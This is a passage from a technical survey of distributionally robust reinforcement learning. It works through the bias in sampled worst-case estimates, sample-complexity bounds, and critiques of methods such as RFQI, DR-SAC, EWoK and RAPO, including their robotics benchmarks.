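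With two next states the average estimate is 6.19, which is still too high. The reason is Jensen's inequality. Let $\hat Z_\beta$ be the average of $e^{-V/\beta}$ over the sampled next states, and $Z_\beta$ its true expectation. The function −ln is convex, so

$$\mathbb E\big[-\beta\ln\hat Z_\beta\big]\;\ge\;-\beta\ln Z_\beta .$$

Choosing the β that is best for the sample, rather than for the true distribution, can only raise the estimate further. The error therefore has the same sign on average at every update, so repeated updates do not cancel it, and the policy looks safer than it is.

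For a fixed threshold, the total variation dual is linear in the nominal expectation, so one sampled next state would give an unbiased estimate. But the best threshold depends on the whole distribution. If the program picks the threshold separately for each observed next state, the estimate is (1 − δ)V(s′) + δ min V. At radius 0.1, this averages 6.12 in the example instead of the correct 5.8. The program would be solving a less cautious problem, because 6.12 is exactly the answer for a contamination set of weight 0.1.

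Jiao and Li avoid this by taking the threshold from the values of an earlier stage of training. Their method learns from a single trajectory and stores only one set of values per state-action pair. It relies on the trajectory returning to the same pairs many times, as happens in a finite problem.

In a continuous space, a dataset almost never contains the same state-action pair twice, and nobody can return a real robot to exactly the same joint angles and speeds to sample a second outcome. The lack of a second sample is usually called the double-sampling problem. A simulator that engineers can reset avoids it only if its transitions are random, because a KL ball around a deterministic simulator contains no other transition model.

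### Random batch sizes

With a resettable simulator, it is possible to remove the bias completely. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, use a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator, which works as follows for each state-action pair:

1. Draw a random whole number N, which equals n with probability $p_n=g(1-g)^n$.
2. Draw $2^{N+1}$ next states from the simulator.
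3. Compute the KL dual from all of them, then from each half separately, and subtract the average of the two halves from the first result. Call the difference Δ.
4. Use $V(s_1')+\Delta/p_N$ as the estimate, where $s_1'$ is the first next state.

Dividing by $p_N$ makes every batch size count fully on average, however rarely it comes up. If $D_n$ is the dual computed from n next states, the expected estimate is therefore

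$$\mathbb E[D_1]+\big(\mathbb E[D_2]-\mathbb E[D_1]\big)+\big(\mathbb E[D_4]-\mathbb E[D_2]\big)+\dots$$

Everything cancels except the limit of the last terms, which is the exact worst-case value.

The average number of next states sampled is 2g/(2g − 1), or 5 for the recommended g = 5/8. Wang and colleagues also treat the reward as uncertain, which takes another 5 samples. For g of ½ or less the average is infinite, as in the 2022 version of the method by Liu and coauthors. For g of ¾ or more, the proof no longer bounds the variance. In a test on inventory control, the new version needed fewer samples than the 2022 version at every level of error.

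At an average of five next states per inner problem, the run with 256 million inner problems would take about 1.3 billion simulated transitions. Batch sizes would vary widely, with about 14,000 inner problems needing more than 2,000 next states each and about two needing more than a million.

Individual estimates can be far off, too. Suppose N = 0 and the two next states are worth 0 and 10. The dual gives 3.43 when applied to both states together and an average of 5 when applied to each separately, so Δ is −1.57, and dividing by 5/8 gives −2.51. If the state worth 0 came first, the estimate is −2.51, which is lower than the value of any state.

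The guarantee reflects this noise. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples per state-action pair is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\delta^{4}\,p^{6}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}\,\varepsilon^{2}},$$

where p is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. For p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first two factors alone multiply to 1.6 × 10¹¹. Wang and colleagues believe that the bound is loose, and the error in their tests grew more slowly with 1/(1 − γ) than it allows.

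Later methods accept some bias. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) caps N, which leaves a bias that shrinks as the cap rises. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* does the same for KL and chi-square sets without discounting. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) draws a fixed batch of next states for each state-action pair and controls the bias through the batch size. Its bounds contain p³ where the multilevel bound contains p⁶, so a plain average over a moderate batch seems to be at least as good.

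### How many samples robust learning needs

Those bounds apply to particular algorithms. To measure how much data the problem itself requires, researchers assume a simulator that can generate next states for any state-action pair, and count the samples needed to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. The table uses the bounds collected in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, which also contributes the newest KL bounds. Constants and logarithmic factors are omitted, and the KL entries use p = 0.1, where p is the smallest positive transition probability.

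| Uncertainty set | Samples, as a multiple of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | $\min\{1,\,(1-\gamma)/\delta\}$ | 0.1 |
| Chi-square | from $1+\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$ to $1+\frac{\sqrt\delta}{1-\gamma}$ | 11 to 33 |
| KL | from $\max\{1,\frac{\delta e^\delta}{1-\gamma},\frac{\delta^2(1-\gamma)}{p}\}$ to $\min\{e^{2\delta/p},1+\frac{2\sqrt\delta}{p},\frac2p\}+\frac{\sqrt\delta}{1-\gamma}$ | 11 to 39 |

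For 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 1 (1% of the highest possible return), the figure for ordinary learning is 10¹⁰ samples. The last column compares each uncertainty set only with ordinary learning because radii are not comparable between sets.

Robust learning with total variation takes less data than ordinary learning because the values of different states are closer together. At every step, the worst-case dynamics can move the process from any state to the worst one with probability δ, so a good starting position matters little after about 1/δ steps. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, the robust values of two states differ by at most 1/δ, however long the task lasts. At δ = 0.1 they differ by at most 10, while ordinary values at γ = 0.99 can differ by 100. Smaller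 differences are easier to estimate, but the robust problem is also more pessimistic, and long-term planning matters less in it.

Rare next states matter with KL sets because the worst-case model can make a bad outcome many times more likely, and the learner can't allow for an outcome that hasn't appeared in its samples. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the upper bound in the table rises from 39 to about 660 while the lower bound stays at 11, so the true requirement could be anywhere between them. The extra requirement disappears when the radius is below both p and (1 − γ)², which is 0.0001 here.

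At the other extreme, once the radius reaches ln(1/p), nature can put all the probability on the worst possible next state. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, not how likely they are. That takes about 1/p samples per state-action pair, whatever the value of ε. For p = 0.01 and a radius above 4.6, a thousand samples would miss a given possible next state less than once in 20,000 trials.

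### When training never reaches the dangerous states

These counts are for a simulator that can start in any state. Often the learner has to run complete episodes and can only see states that its own actions lead to. Lu and colleagues show that such data may not be enough, however much the learner collects.

Their example has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with a reward of 0. Episodes last three steps and start in the good state. Under the nominal kernel, the process never leaves it. In the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability 0.9, say, and the other with probability 0.5, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The worst-case kernel in a total variation ball of radius 0.1 moves the process from the good state to the bad state with probability 0.1. Choosing the better action there raises the robust value by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Training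 under the nominal kernel never reaches the bad state, so the learner can only guess, and its average loss stays at 0.02 however many episodes it trains for.

The difficulty is much the same when the bad state is reachable but very rare. If an episode has 30 steps and each transition leads to the bad state with probability 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, the learner would need tens of millions of episodes to see it once. An engineer with a resettable simulator can avoid this problem by starting some episodes in unusual states, such as halfway through a fall.

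Lu and colleagues also identify a case that learners can solve from complete episodes. They assume that some state has a robust value of zero, for instance because a fallen robot earns nothing more. Nature then does best to send a fraction ρ of transitions to that state, where there is nothing to learn. For values that reach zero, they prove that

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[V]\;=\;(1-\rho)\min_{P\le \hat P/(1-\rho)}\mathbb E_P[V].$$

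The minimum on the right covers only next states that occur in training. In the example with values 10, 6 and 0 and ρ = 0.1, the right side is 0.9 × 6.44, or about 5.8, as before. Under this assumption, the number of episodes grows in proportion to min{H, 1/ρ}H²SA/ε², where H is the length of an episode. At ρ = 0 this matches the best possible growth rate for ordinary learning.

KL and chi-square balls never add next states outside the nominal support, so they rule out the two-state example. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) gives learning guarantees for both without assuming a state of value zero, and argues that rarely visited states do not affect these sets. That is roughly right for chi-square, where a radius of 0.05 allows a probability of one in a billion to rise to about one in 140,000. With the same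 radius, a KL ball allows it to rise to about one in 280. The paper's KL bound accordingly grows with the inverse of the smallest transition probability. It also contains the factor exp(2H²), which does not appear in the corresponding lower bound. This factor is about 10⁸⁷ for episodes of ten steps, so the bound is of little use for estimating practical training times.

### What function approximation breaks

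All the counts so far grow with the number of states, so they give no useful guarantee for a continuous state space. Estimating values with a formula that has few parameters shares information between states, but the convergence argument for robust updates then fails.

A small example shows how. Suppose that every reward is zero, so all the true values are zero, and that the program estimates the value of state 1 as w and of state 2 as 2w. Under the nominal kernel, state 1 always leads back to itself, and all the data come from there. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary update replaces w by 0.99w, so any error shrinks. Now take a contamination set of weight 0.05, and let w be negative. State 2 looks worse than state 1, and the robust update gives

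$$0.99\,(0.95\,w+0.05\cdot 2w)=1.04\,w .$$

The error grows by 4% with each update and is 48 times as large after 100 updates, even though the program has solved every inner problem exactly. This could not happen with a table, because state 2 would have its own entry.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that the robust update shrinks the largest error over all states, while fitting a function to data controls the average squared error, so combining the two steps may not shrink either error. An earlier convergence result assumed that no transition is more than 1/γ times as likely under nature's kernel as under the nominal one, which allows an increase of only about 1% at γ = 0.99. Another approach is to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the robust Bellman equation, but this objective is not convex, so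 gradient steps can stop at a poor solution.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, prove a guarantee that depends on the "robust Bellman–Eluder dimension" rather than on the number of states or actions. This dimension is roughly the number of times a new policy can reveal errors in the estimated values that data from earlier policies did not show. The guarantee is useful when this number is small, as it is for some structured problems, but it need not be small for a large neural network.

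### Linear models with few inner problems

Stronger assumptions about the dynamics can make the inner problem much easier to solve. In the factor models described earlier, every next-state distribution is a mixture of d unknown distributions with known weights. But if each state-action pair has its own uncertainty ball, the robust values are no longer linear in those weights. Suppose that one factor always leads to a state with value 10 and another to a state with value 0, and that the total variation radius is 0.1. The worst-case values of the two factors are 9 and 0. A pair that mixes them equally has a worst-case value of 4, whereas linearity would require 4.5.

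In *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Xu put the balls around the factors instead, which gives 4.5 and keeps the values linear. The algorithm then solves d dual problems at each time step, one per factor, regardless of the number of states. It estimates the expectations by regression on all the recorded transitions, so no pair has to appear twice. The guarantee requires more varied data than ordinary learning does, because the data must cover what the best robust policy would encounter under every kernel in the set.

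A learner that collects data as it goes would normally have to solve these problems again after each episode. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2026) does so only when it has enough new information. It keeps a matrix for each time step that summarises which mixtures of factors it has observed, and recalculates the policy when the determinant of any of these matrices has doubled since the last recalculation. This happens at most dH log(1 + H²K) times over K episodes.

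The stated bound on the total number of dual solves is 2d²H log(1 + H²K), compared with dK for the previous method. With 10 factors (d), 100 steps per episode (H) and a million episodes (K), that is at most about 460,000 solves instead of 10 million. Both totals appear to count a single time step. At one millisecond per solve, all 100 steps would take about 13 hours instead of nearly 12 days. Below about 40,000 episodes, the bound doesn't guarantee fewer solves than the previous method.

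The average shortfall from the best robust value decreases like

$$\frac{dH\min\{1/\rho,H\}}{\sqrt K},$$

which is within a factor of √H of the best possible rate. But this holds only for very large K. In the earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues state the full bound, which has a further term of $d^{15}H^{13}/K$. In the example with 10 factors and 100 steps, that term is 10⁴¹/K. The theorem also assumes a state of value zero, and that every possible policy encounters all the factors often enough to learn about them.

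The factor model is a serious restriction for robots. Each factor is a distribution over next states that does not depend on the current state. Because a robot's next position is always close to its current one, the model would need roughly one factor for every small region of the state space. With 17 continuous quantities, there would be too many regions, just as there are too many cells in a grid.

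### Mixtures of simulators

Li and colleagues build their uncertainty set from K complete transition kernels, for example a drone simulator with K different wind conditions, or an inventory model with low, normal and peak demand. In each state, nature chooses a mixture of the kernels' transition probabilities from that state, with the same weights for all actions.

Using a mixture set also avoids having to choose a radius for a KL ball, which is hard in high dimensions. Suppose a state has 100 coordinates with independent Gaussian noise, and the simulator's predicted mean may be off by a tenth of a standard deviation in each. The KL divergence is then 0.005 per coordinate and 0.5 in total. A ball of radius 0.5 includes these small errors, but it also includes a kernel that is off by a full standard deviation in a single coordinate, which may be far more damaging. With a mixture set, the engineer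 decides which errors are possible by choosing the simulators.

With free weights, nature's decision in each state reduces to comparing K numbers. The method evaluates a fixed policy by repeating these steps:

1. Hold nature's weights fixed and estimate the policy's values from simulated transitions.
2. Estimate how much the policy would earn in a given state if nature used each of the K kernels there.
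3. Shift nature's weights towards the kernels with low returns, using weights that fall exponentially with the sum of the estimates so far.

When nature's weights are fixed, the values satisfy an ordinary Bellman equation, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased target and avoids the double-sampling problem. The program computes weights only for the states it encounters, so the amount of computation per round doesn't depend on the total number of states. The final answer is an average over the rounds.

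Li and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for error ε grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, both for evaluating a policy and for finding the best one. No method can improve on that rate, even in ordinary, non-robust reinforcement learning. The result holds for any discount factor and however much the transition kernels differ. With linear value estimates, it holds up to the linear approximation error.

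If the uncertain parameter is continuous, as wind speed is, the engineer can sample K values of it and use one kernel for each. The error shrinks like 1/√K, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many kernels. The set also allows the mixture to change from state to state, so it has the drawback described earlier for a payload that stays fixed. The theory covers a finite set of actions and linear value estimates, while most learned robot controllers choose continuous motor commands and estimate values with neural networks.

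## Learning the worst case from a nominal model or dataset

A run with 256 million inner problems is slow mainly because the program searches for a new dual variable in each one. Similar state-action pairs usually need similar dual variables, so the program can instead train one additional neural network to predict them. Other methods avoid dual variables by choosing an uncertainty set whose worst case is easier to compute, or by drawing bad next states directly from a simulator.

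### One learned threshold for total variation sets

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, introduced robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which learns from a fixed dataset of transitions recorded under the nominal kernel. They assume that there is a "fail state", such as a robot lying on the ground, which the process never leaves and where every reward is zero. If no reward is negative, the lowest value of any state is then zero, and the program doesn't have to search for it. The total variation dual becomes

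$$\max_{g\ge 0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\min(V,g)]-\rho\,g\Big\},$$

where ρ is the radius and g the threshold above which nature redirects transitions. RFQI replaces the separate thresholds with one function g(s,a). It starts with all values at zero and repeats two steps:

1. Fit g by minimising the average of $\max\{g(s,a)-V(s'),0\}-(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)$ over all recorded transitions.
2. Compute the target $r+\gamma\,[\min(V(s'),g(s,a))-\rho\,g(s,a)]$ for each transition, and fit the action values to these targets by least squares.

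The final policy takes the action with the highest value in each state.

The first step is standard quantile regression. The best g(s,a) is the threshold that the next state's value stays below with probability 1 − ρ. In the earlier example, with next states worth 10, 6 and 0, the threshold is again 10 for ρ = 0.1 and 6 for ρ = 0.6.

Panaganti and colleagues bound how far the final policy's robust value falls short of the best one. The bound has three parts, which come from stopping after finitely many rounds, using functions that cannot represent the values or thresholds exactly, and having limited data. The dataset must cover every state-action pair that any policy would visit under the nominal kernel. It needn't provide extra coverage for other kernels, because nature only redirects transitions to the fail state, so the process visits no other state more often than under the nominal kernel.

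The bound is too loose to say how much data a robot needs. The part for limited data is

$$\frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\,L}{N}},$$

where N is the number of transitions, C is at least 1 and measures gaps in the data's coverage, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. With ρ = 0.1, γ = 0.9, C = 1, L = 10 and a million transitions, it comes to about 2,100, although no return can exceed 10.

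Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by changing the force on the cart, adding random actions, and varying the stiffness of the leg's joints. RFQI kept more of its reward than non-robust methods did. On CartPole, it did about as well as an earlier "soft-robust" method, which needs training data from several models instead of one.

These simulators are deterministic, which makes the results harder to interpret. If an action always leads to the same next state, the worst case sends a fraction ρ of the transitions to the fail state. The exact robust target is r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′), which is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With ρ = 0.2, for example, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.79. An ordinary algorithm with that smaller discount factor would be a useful baseline, because it solves the same robust problem without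 a dual function.

### What a badly fitted dual function does

An earlier section showed that a poor dual variable makes the target too low when the program computes the expectation exactly. The table compares a total variation set of radius 0.1 with a KL set of radius 0.05 in the example. The last row shows the result of fitting the dual function to each recorded transition separately.

| Dual function | Total variation target | KL target |
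|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.80 | 5.55 |
| Too small | 4.20 (threshold 6) | 5.39 (β = 8) |
| Too large | 4.80 (threshold 20) | 5.42 (β = 20) |
| Fitted to each transition separately | 6.12 | 6.80 |

Total variation targets are more sensitive to a poor fit than KL targets. The total variation dual is piecewise linear with a corner at its maximum, so the loss grows in proportion to the error in the threshold. The KL dual is flat near its maximum, so small errors have little effect.

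A target that is too low is safe as a guarantee, but it can lead to a worse policy. In the earlier example, a second action always leads to a state with value 6, and its total variation target is 5.4. The first action is better, with a target of 5.8, but a threshold of 6 lowers that target to 4.2, so the policy chooses the second action. RFQI's bound includes such errors, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, where no return exceeds 100, an average dual error of 0.01 can add 99 to the bound.

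Overfitting instead makes the average target too high. A very flexible network could set each threshold to the value of the one recorded next state, which brings back the double-sampling problem. RFQI avoids this only if the threshold function is smooth enough to combine information from similar state-action pairs.

The convergence proof also holds when the dual function is poor. Kim and Sreenath prove for KL sets that, with any fixed dual function whose values are positive, the update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The updates therefore converge to values no higher than the true robust ones if the expectations are exact and the values are stored in a table. This argument fails for neural networks because fitting a network can increase the largest error.

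### Generating next states for KL sets

The KL dual needs several next states for each state-action pair, even if the program learns β as a function. Training that function on one recorded next state per pair would shrink β to zero and leave the double-sampling problem unsolved.

Cui and colleagues therefore train a generative model to produce further next states. Their method, DR-SAC, is a robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network and value networks together and adds a bonus for random behaviour. It also learns from a fixed dataset. Each update consists of these steps:

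1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random noise into plausible outputs, to predict next states from the recorded transitions.
2. Generate several next states for each state-action pair in the batch.
3. Take five gradient steps to raise the average KL dual over the batch by adjusting the network for β.
4. Train the value networks on the resulting robust targets.
5. Update the policy as in ordinary SAC.

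Generating more next states reduces the upward bias quickly. If the generator were perfect, ten samples would give a target about 0.07 too high on average in the example with β = 12.9. More samples don't correct the generator's errors, because those errors move the centre of the uncertainty set.

Cui and colleagues prove that the exact version of the method converges to the best robust policy when the number of actions is finite. They also bound the loss from an imperfect model of the next states, but the bound contains the factor $e^{V_{\max}/\underline\beta}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value and $\underline\beta$ is at most ½. For rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is at least 485 million. Neither result covers the practical method, which uses continuous actions and neural networks.

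As with RFQI, the source of DR-SAC's robustness is in question, because four of the five test tasks (Pendulum, Cartpole, Reacher and HalfCheetah) are deterministic in their standard form. A KL ball around a deterministic kernel contains no other kernel, so with a perfect generator DR-SAC would be the same as ordinary SAC. On these tasks, any protection from the worst-case step must therefore come from the spread of the generated next states. This spread is an error of the generator, and it acts as an uncertainty set that nobody explicitly chose.

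The choice of generator mattered in the tests. On Pendulum, DR-SAC did better than SAC when the autoencoder's internal noise vector had between 5 and 20 dimensions. Diffusion models gave similar robustness but took at least 4.5 times as long to train. Normalizing flows, another kind of generative model, were unstable even without perturbations.

### How much time the learned function saves

To measure how much time the learned function saves, Cui and colleagues also trained a version of DR-SAC that solves for β separately for every state-action pair. On Pendulum, this version took 260 minutes for 8,000 updates, while the version with the learned function took 4.7 minutes for 10,000, less than 2% of the time. The two policies were about equally robust to changes in the pendulum's mass and length.

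With 256 pairs per batch, the separate searches took about 7.6 milliseconds each. At that rate, a run of a million updates would take more than three weeks, compared with about eight hours for the learned function. However, the separate searches called a general-purpose optimiser for one pair at a time. Solving the whole batch in parallel would have been a stronger baseline, since the KL dual has only one unknown per pair.

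On three tasks, Cui and colleagues also compared both robust methods with the ordinary methods they extend. Training times are in minutes.

| Method | Cartpole | LunarLander | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| DR-SAC (robust version of SAC) | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| RFQI (robust version of fitted Q-iteration) | 93 | 238 | 159 |

DR-SAC took 2 to 2.5 times as long to train as SAC, while RFQI took 11 to 14 times as long as fitted Q-iteration. RFQI's slowdown was larger mainly because it takes 1,000 gradient steps to fit its dual function in each update, where DR-SAC takes five. On LunarLander, RFQI with five steps finished in 12 minutes, faster than DR-SAC, but its performance dropped sharply even without perturbations.

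The shape of the two duals probably explains part of the difference. RFQI's loss has a constant small slope, ρ, when a threshold is above all the next-state values, so a network that starts with poor thresholds there corrects them slowly. Near the best threshold, the error in the target is still proportional to the error in the threshold. DR-SAC can stop after a few steps because a roughly correct β is good enough. But the two programs also differ in their uncertainty sets and the ordinary algorithms they build on, so the timings don't isolate the effect of the dual.

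### What the perturbation tests measured

DR-SAC generally kept more of its reward than SAC when Cui and colleagues changed the simulators. With engine power in LunarLander changed by 20%, DR-SAC averaged 240, while every other method fell below 180. With power reduced by 30%, DR-SAC's reward was 9.8 times that of SAC, but this ratio can be large simply because SAC's reward was close to zero. The gains were modest on HalfCheetah, a running robot with a much larger state space. When the damping of its back leg varied by up to 50%, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 while SAC fell below 5,950.

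The comparison with RFQI is less informative because RFQI and fitted Q-iteration both did badly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even without perturbations, which left no robustness to compare. Cui and colleagues suggest the datasets were unsuitable. The data contained 30% to 50% random actions, while the code for both methods favours actions close to those in the data.

Pendulum also violates RFQI's assumption about the fail state. Its rewards are negative, so zero is better than the value of any ordinary state. If the program uses these rewards unchanged, the best non-negative threshold is zero, and RFQI's target becomes the non-robust one.

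Cui and colleagues tried several radii for DR-SAC, kept the one that performed most robustly, and used the same value for RFQI, although the radii are not comparable between the two methods. On Cartpole both were 0.75, which in RFQI's total variation ball allows the worst case to redirect three quarters of all transitions. A fairer test would have tuned RFQI's radius too.

Some of the tests changed something other than the dynamics. Cui and colleagues added noise to the observations in Pendulum, Cartpole and Reacher, which leaves the transition kernel unchanged. Good results there are useful, but they don't follow from optimizing the worst case over kernels. The tests that altered pendulum length, engine power or joint damping are more relevant evidence.

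### Choosing sets that few samples can handle

Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced RNAC, a robust natural actor-critic method, in 2023. It makes the inner problem easy to solve by changing the uncertainty set to one of two kinds.

The first kind builds the sampling into its definition. The simulator draws, say, two next states from the nominal kernel, and nature then decides how to weight them, within a limit. If it may put up to 60% of the weight on the worse one, the target is

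$$0.4\,\max(V_1,V_2)+0.6\,\min(V_1,V_2).$$

In the example this averages 6.41, compared with a nominal value of 6.8. The set contains exactly the distributions that this procedure can produce from two draws, so two samples give an unbiased target and avoid the double-sampling problem. But the method protects only against those distributions. In a deterministic simulator both draws are the same, so the method has no effect unless someone adds noise.

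The second kind uses test functions, which an earlier section introduced. Suppose the value function is a weighted sum of features of the next state plus a constant, $V=w_0+\sum_i w_i\phi_i$. The set contains every distribution for which no combination of features with weights of total length 1 changes its average by more than ρ. Since the rest of V is such a combination multiplied by the length of w, nature can lower the expected value by at most ρ‖w‖, and the robust target becomes

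$$r+\gamma\Big(\mathbb E_{\hat P}[V]-\rho\,\lVert w\rVert\Big).$$

For instance, if the only feature is a cart's position, theState's value falls by 2 per metre, and the cart's average position may shift by 0.05 metres, the penalty is 0.1. The penalty doesn't depend on the next state, so one recorded transition is enough for an unbiased target. Ma and colleagues list this set and RNAC's method for learning values from samples among the components they can use for robust problems with constraints.

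If every state-action pair has the same radius, however, the penalty lowers the targets of all actions equally. When the formula is exact and the features can represent the values, the robust values are the nominal values minus a constant, so the best robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy. The penalty can change the policy only if the radius varies between pairs or if the penalty changes how the value function is fitted.

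With neural networks, the penalty probably matters mainly through its effect on how the value function is fitted. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) penalises all the parameters of the value network except the constant in its last layer. This is ordinary weight regularisation, which tends to make the value function smoother. The penalty no longer corresponds to a fixed uncertainty set, because in many networks doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the penalty without changing any value.

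RNAC is guaranteed to converge to the best robust policy for its own uncertainty sets, up to function approximation error. This does not imply a guarantee for total variation or KL sets. A later section covers ADARL's direct comparison with RNAC.

### Resampling next states from a simulator

EWoK, short for "estimating the worst kernel", changes the training data and leaves the learning algorithm alone. The method, which *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) introduced, uses the exponential weights that turn the nominal kernel into the worst kernel in a KL set. A number $\kappa_{sa}$ for each state-action pair plays the role of β, and v is the value function. EWoK imitates the worst kernel as follows:

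1. Draw N possible next states from the simulator.
2. Weight each one by $e^{-v(s')/\kappa}$, using the current value network, and pick one at random according to the weights.
3. Continue from the chosen state and store the transition.
4. Train the policy and value network on the stored transitions with any ordinary algorithm.

An engineer can therefore keep an existing training program and replace only the simulator's step function. The policy also trains on the states that the worst kernel leads to. The gradient of the robust return requires both the values and the visit frequencies under that kernel, and EWoK approximates both. It can also reach dangerous states that are rare under the nominal kernel, if they appear among the N candidates.

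With too few candidates, the simulated kernel is milder than the true worst kernel. In the example with κ = 12.9, the chosen next state has an average value of 6.26 when N = 2 and about 5.7 when N = 10, compared with 5.55 under the true worst kernel. A larger N requires more simulation because every training step needs N simulator calls.

By the convergence theorem, alternating between computing the values and finding the worst kernel for those values converges to the robust value and a worst kernel. The theorem applies to exact updates with $\kappa_{sa}$ matched to the uncertainty set. The practical algorithm instead uses a single κ, which fixes the penalty for deviating from the nominal kernel and lets the radius vary. The resulting kernel deviates more where the next states differ more in value, and multiplying all rewards by ten makes the method more pessimistic unless κ grows by the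 same factor. The simulator must be able to restart from a given state, and it must be random, because with a deterministic simulator all N candidates are identical and reweighting them has no effect.

### Learned temperatures and reweighted simulators

Kim and Sreenath's robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO) handles deterministic simulators by running K of them with different physical parameters, such as masses and friction. It treats the mixture as the nominal kernel and applies a KL budget twice.

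At the level of the simulators, RAPO gives more weight to those where the policy does badly. It scores simulator k by the average value $h_k$ of the next states it produces, and sets

$$w_k\propto\rho_k\,e^{-b\,h_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the starting weight. A one-dimensional search finds the b for which the weights use up their KL budget. At the level of single transitions, a second network predicts the inverse temperature 1/β for each state-action pair, and the program computes the KL dual from m next states drawn from the reweighted mixture. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then trains on the robust targets.

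Kim and Sreenath justify the second network by the computation needed to search for the temperature at every step, but their pseudocode still includes such a search. After the network predicts a temperature, a bisection adjusts it to meet the KL budget. This adjustment seems necessary because the network's training loss favours low targets, whereas the correct temperature gives the highest dual value. In the example, the network could lower its loss by moving β from 12.9 to 100, where the dual formula gives 1.73 instead of 5.55. The KL term in the loss would not prevent this, because it penalises only temperatures that tilt the distribution too much.

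The guaranteed bound grows only with the square of the temperature error, but on its own it therefore provides little information about the network. Sampling the next states adds a separate error. Kim and Sreenath note that averaging over m samples biases the dual upwards, and suggest subtracting a correction that shrinks as m grows.

RAPO's dual protects against kernels beyond the finite list of simulators, as the paper argues, but only in a narrow sense. A KL ball around a mixture of K deterministic simulators contains only other mixtures of the same K next states. Nature can therefore vary the weights across states, which no single simulator does, but it cannot produce a next state that none of the simulators produces. According to the pseudocode, RAPO also collects its training runs in the nominal environment, so its policy updates combine robust values with nominal visit frequencies.

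The experiments are nevertheless among the more relevant ones, because they vary the dynamics. Kim and Sreenath trained on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque scaled by factors of 0.8 to 1.2, then tested with factors of 0.5 to 1.5. RAPO matched PPO inside the training range and outperformed all the baselines outside it. In a second task, a quadrotor had to move a payload on a cable along a set path. The test payload weighed 0.5 kilograms and the cable was one metre long, both twice the training maximum.

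| Method | Tracking error in the training range (cm) | Tracking error outside it (cm) | Crashes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst runs | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| RARL, which trains against an adversary | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The tracking errors exclude crashed runs, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. Each crash rate supposedly comes from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%, so the actual number of episodes was probably larger. With 20 episodes, zero crashes would still be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

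Removing either the second network or the reweighting made the policies less robust on Walker2d, and removing both made them the least robust. Normalised return on Ant, a four-legged robot, rose from 0.50 with an ensemble of four simulators to 0.62 with 16, and was 0.61 with 32. Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO needs more computation per step than PPO and that all the runs in this comparison finished within 45 minutes.

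### Taking the worst of several learned models

Without a simulator, a program can learn several models of the dynamics from the dataset and plan against the worst of them. This is the approach of *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, which also keeps each new policy close to the previous one. In round i, the method looks for the policy with the best worst-case value of

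$$\hat J(\pi,P;\pi_i)=\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big].$$

The KL penalty here applies to the policy and is separate from the radius of an uncertainty set. With this penalty, each update multiplies every action's probability by $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ and normalises the results. If α = 1 and two equally likely actions have robust values that differ by 1, the better action becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other after one round, and about 22,000 times as likely after ten rounds if the difference stays the same.

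Because staying with the old policy costs no penalty, the robust return J never falls from one round to the next:

$$J(\pi_{i+1})\;\ge\;\min_P\hat J(\pi_{i+1},P;\pi_i)\;\ge\;\min_P\hat J(\pi_i,P;\pi_i)\;=\;J(\pi_i).$$

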